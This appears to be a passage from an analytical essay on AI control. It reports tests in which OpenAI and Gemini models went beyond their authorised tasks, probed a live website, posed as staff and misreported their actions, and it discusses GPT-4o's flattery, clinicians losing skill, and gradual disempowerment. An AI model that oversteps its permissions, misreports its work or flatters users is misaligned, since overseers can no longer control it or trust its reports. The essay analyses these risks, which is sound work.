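Careful tests disagree about which models obey. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases, without the safeguards used in its released version, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI found the opposite when it simulated attacks like the one on the software project. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out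 an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent. Sometimes Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds but went ahead because it seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off in these simulations too, and Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that a model can learn to respect limits in one kind of situation without respecting them in another. A score of zero on a company's own test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in situations the test doesn't cover.

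Counts of incidents are also hard to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. According to *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI*, on the Russian website andreyex.ru, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 episodes of lost control during testing. The first figure is hundreds of times the second, presumably because they count different things, and no court has yet tested California's allegation.

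Impossible tasks recur in these stories. In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents the task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. The same website's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents probed the live site of Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath test, and posed as its staff. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Nobody had told the agents to break in. A person with such orders would probably report that the problems don't exist. Whether agents can learn to do the same matters more for control than where their goals come from.

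### What happens to a model that fails to serve

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September, after internal tests showed that it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking and didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

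OpenAI's decisions support the claim that people discard machines that fail to serve. It gave up a planned release while its rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it had also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and had paused its largest run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It paused again in September.

But "discard" is too strong a word, because OpenAI meant to go on refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says follows users' directions more closely, and by then it had resumed training with the models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This fits Rehak's picture of manufacturers who modify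 a faulty system better than Butler's picture of extinction.

The fault was also linked to a trait customers want. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks and less likely to stop halfway, and Jain said it is hard to get this persistence while keeping an agent within its limits. If buyers reward persistence and only the company's testers look for overreach, selection will favour overreach whenever the testers miss it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face, and it was on public release when the investigators published their findings. So a model that fails to serve people in one setting can stay in use because it serves them well in others.

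GPT-4o complicates the claim in a different way. OpenAI had to correct the model's flattery in April 2025. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 that August, users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* cites research by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University on nearly 1,500 posts from the first protest. In more than a third of the posts, users treated the chatbot as more than a tool, and in over a fifth they called it a companion.

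OpenAI said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o by the end, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them were campaigning eight months later. Their latest demand, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), is that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that others can keep running it. Software developers could still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when that access ends.

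GPT-4o's users won it six more months of service, and the model itself did nothing to bring that about. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, customers complained so much that the company brought the old drink back within three months, and no one concluded that the drink had gained power over its drinkers. But unlike a soft drink, GPT-4o talked to its users, and its warmth and flattery were part of why they wanted it back. Its behaviour therefore affected the decision about its future, even if nothing in the model aimed at that.

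The case also shows that people can disagree about what "the service people expect" means. OpenAI considered the model out of date and said it had a history of telling people what they wanted to hear. The model's admirers thought it served them better than its successors did, but OpenAI's view prevailed because the company held the weights.

### Losing the skill to do without a machine

People can become as dependent on machines as Butler's Erewhonian feared if they forget how to do the work themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this loss of skill in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies partly by how often they find at least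 one adenoma.

In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months after it arrived, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4 per cent). The fall is 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the whole fall reflects lost skill, the doctors missed adenomas they would once have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they examined.

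That is far from certain, because the study compared different patients at different times. The patients in the second period may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. The rate in examinations with the AI system was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before the doctors had it, which suggests that something else changed. Either the doctors lost so much skill in three months that the AI could not make up for it, or part of the fall has another cause. The study doesn't establish that AI made these doctors worse, but it is a good reason to run a longer one with a comparison group of doctors who never use AI.

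People can also come to depend on AI because it produces more than they can check. Suppose a programmer can review 1,200 lines of code a day, at 300 lines an hour for four hours. If a company's agents write 12,000 lines a day, the company needs ten reviewers. If it has only one, it must slow the agents down, leave nine-tenths of the code unread, or have another AI system read it.

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and six days on site. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. The investigators did not notice the agents lying, but say they aren't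 confident that they would have.

The investigators could not have done the investigation in the time they had without the AI, but it did not rule them. They chose the questions, checked samples by hand, changed the instructions when the results were poor, and published their doubts. The AI would have ruled them if its choices had overridden theirs when the two conflicted.

Loss of skill matters because it can bring people who only depend on a system closer to being controlled by it. A doctor who can no longer spot an adenoma is still allowed to overrule the machine, but she can't tell when she should. Her control then depends on someone else being able to check the machine's results.

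Organisations can limit how much this costs them. All the major American banks now use AI agents, for example in payments and wealth management. After the summer's incidents, some began to restrict how long agents may work and to keep passwords and activity records out of their reach, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). One of its sources says that banks are also preparing to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. A bank that can do this could use agents for nearly everything and still be able to stop using them. The plan works only if enough staff stay in practice at doing the agents' work, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

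### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that would involve no break-in at all. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) they argue that people could lose their influence over society even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no system turns hostile. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
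2. AI systems will become able to do more and more of this work at a lower price.
3. Any firm or state that keeps people in these roles will fall behind its rivals, so most will replace them.
4. Institutions that don't need people have less reason to respond to what people want.
5. Each loss makes the next more likely, for instance when firms that run on AI use their wealth to influence the state.
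6. People could eventually lose the power to change course, and perhaps never regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people, whereas Butler's Erewhonian worried that people would come to need machines. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half the country's workers strike, it loses 30 per cent of its revenue while the strike lasts, and it has to negotiate. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and wages bring in only 6 per cent, the same strike costs the government 3 per cent of its revenue.

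Every machine in this story could perfectly obey the firm or ministry that owns it, while most people have less and less say over either. The claim that machines work for "our advantage" would then be true for their owners but for nearly no one else. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper that models such risks as chains of events, follows one branch of the story, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to live. It concludes that much of the remedy would lie in how society absorbs AI and provides for people, and less in how the systems are designed.

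*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, objects that such gradual accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a serious gap, because people who are losing their livelihoods can vote, strike or riot, and firms can't sell much to customers without an income. Progress can also stop for other reasons, as OpenAI's pauses showed. But those pauses lasted only weeks and the company ended them itself, so they are weak evidence that society could impose a long one.

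Political influence also depends less on economic usefulness than the argument suggests. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and are afraid to offend them, because they vote. If votes are enough, people could keep their influence in an economy that did not need their labour. A defender of the argument can answer that votes count only while officials, judges and soldiers uphold the result, and that AI might take over those jobs too. The dispute is then partly about which jobs AI takes over first. People would be much less likely to lose their influence in a country that automated its warehouses but kept its courts and army in human hands than in one that did the reverse.

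Even timely warnings from obedient AI would not solve the problem, because they would not remove competition. An honest adviser could tell every voter and shareholder what was coming, but owners who can't risk falling behind their rivals would still need a rule that binds all of them. Kulveit and colleagues seem to agree, since the measures they call for include comprehensive regulation and international coordination. Governments would have to adopt these measures while they still need their citizens enough to listen to them.
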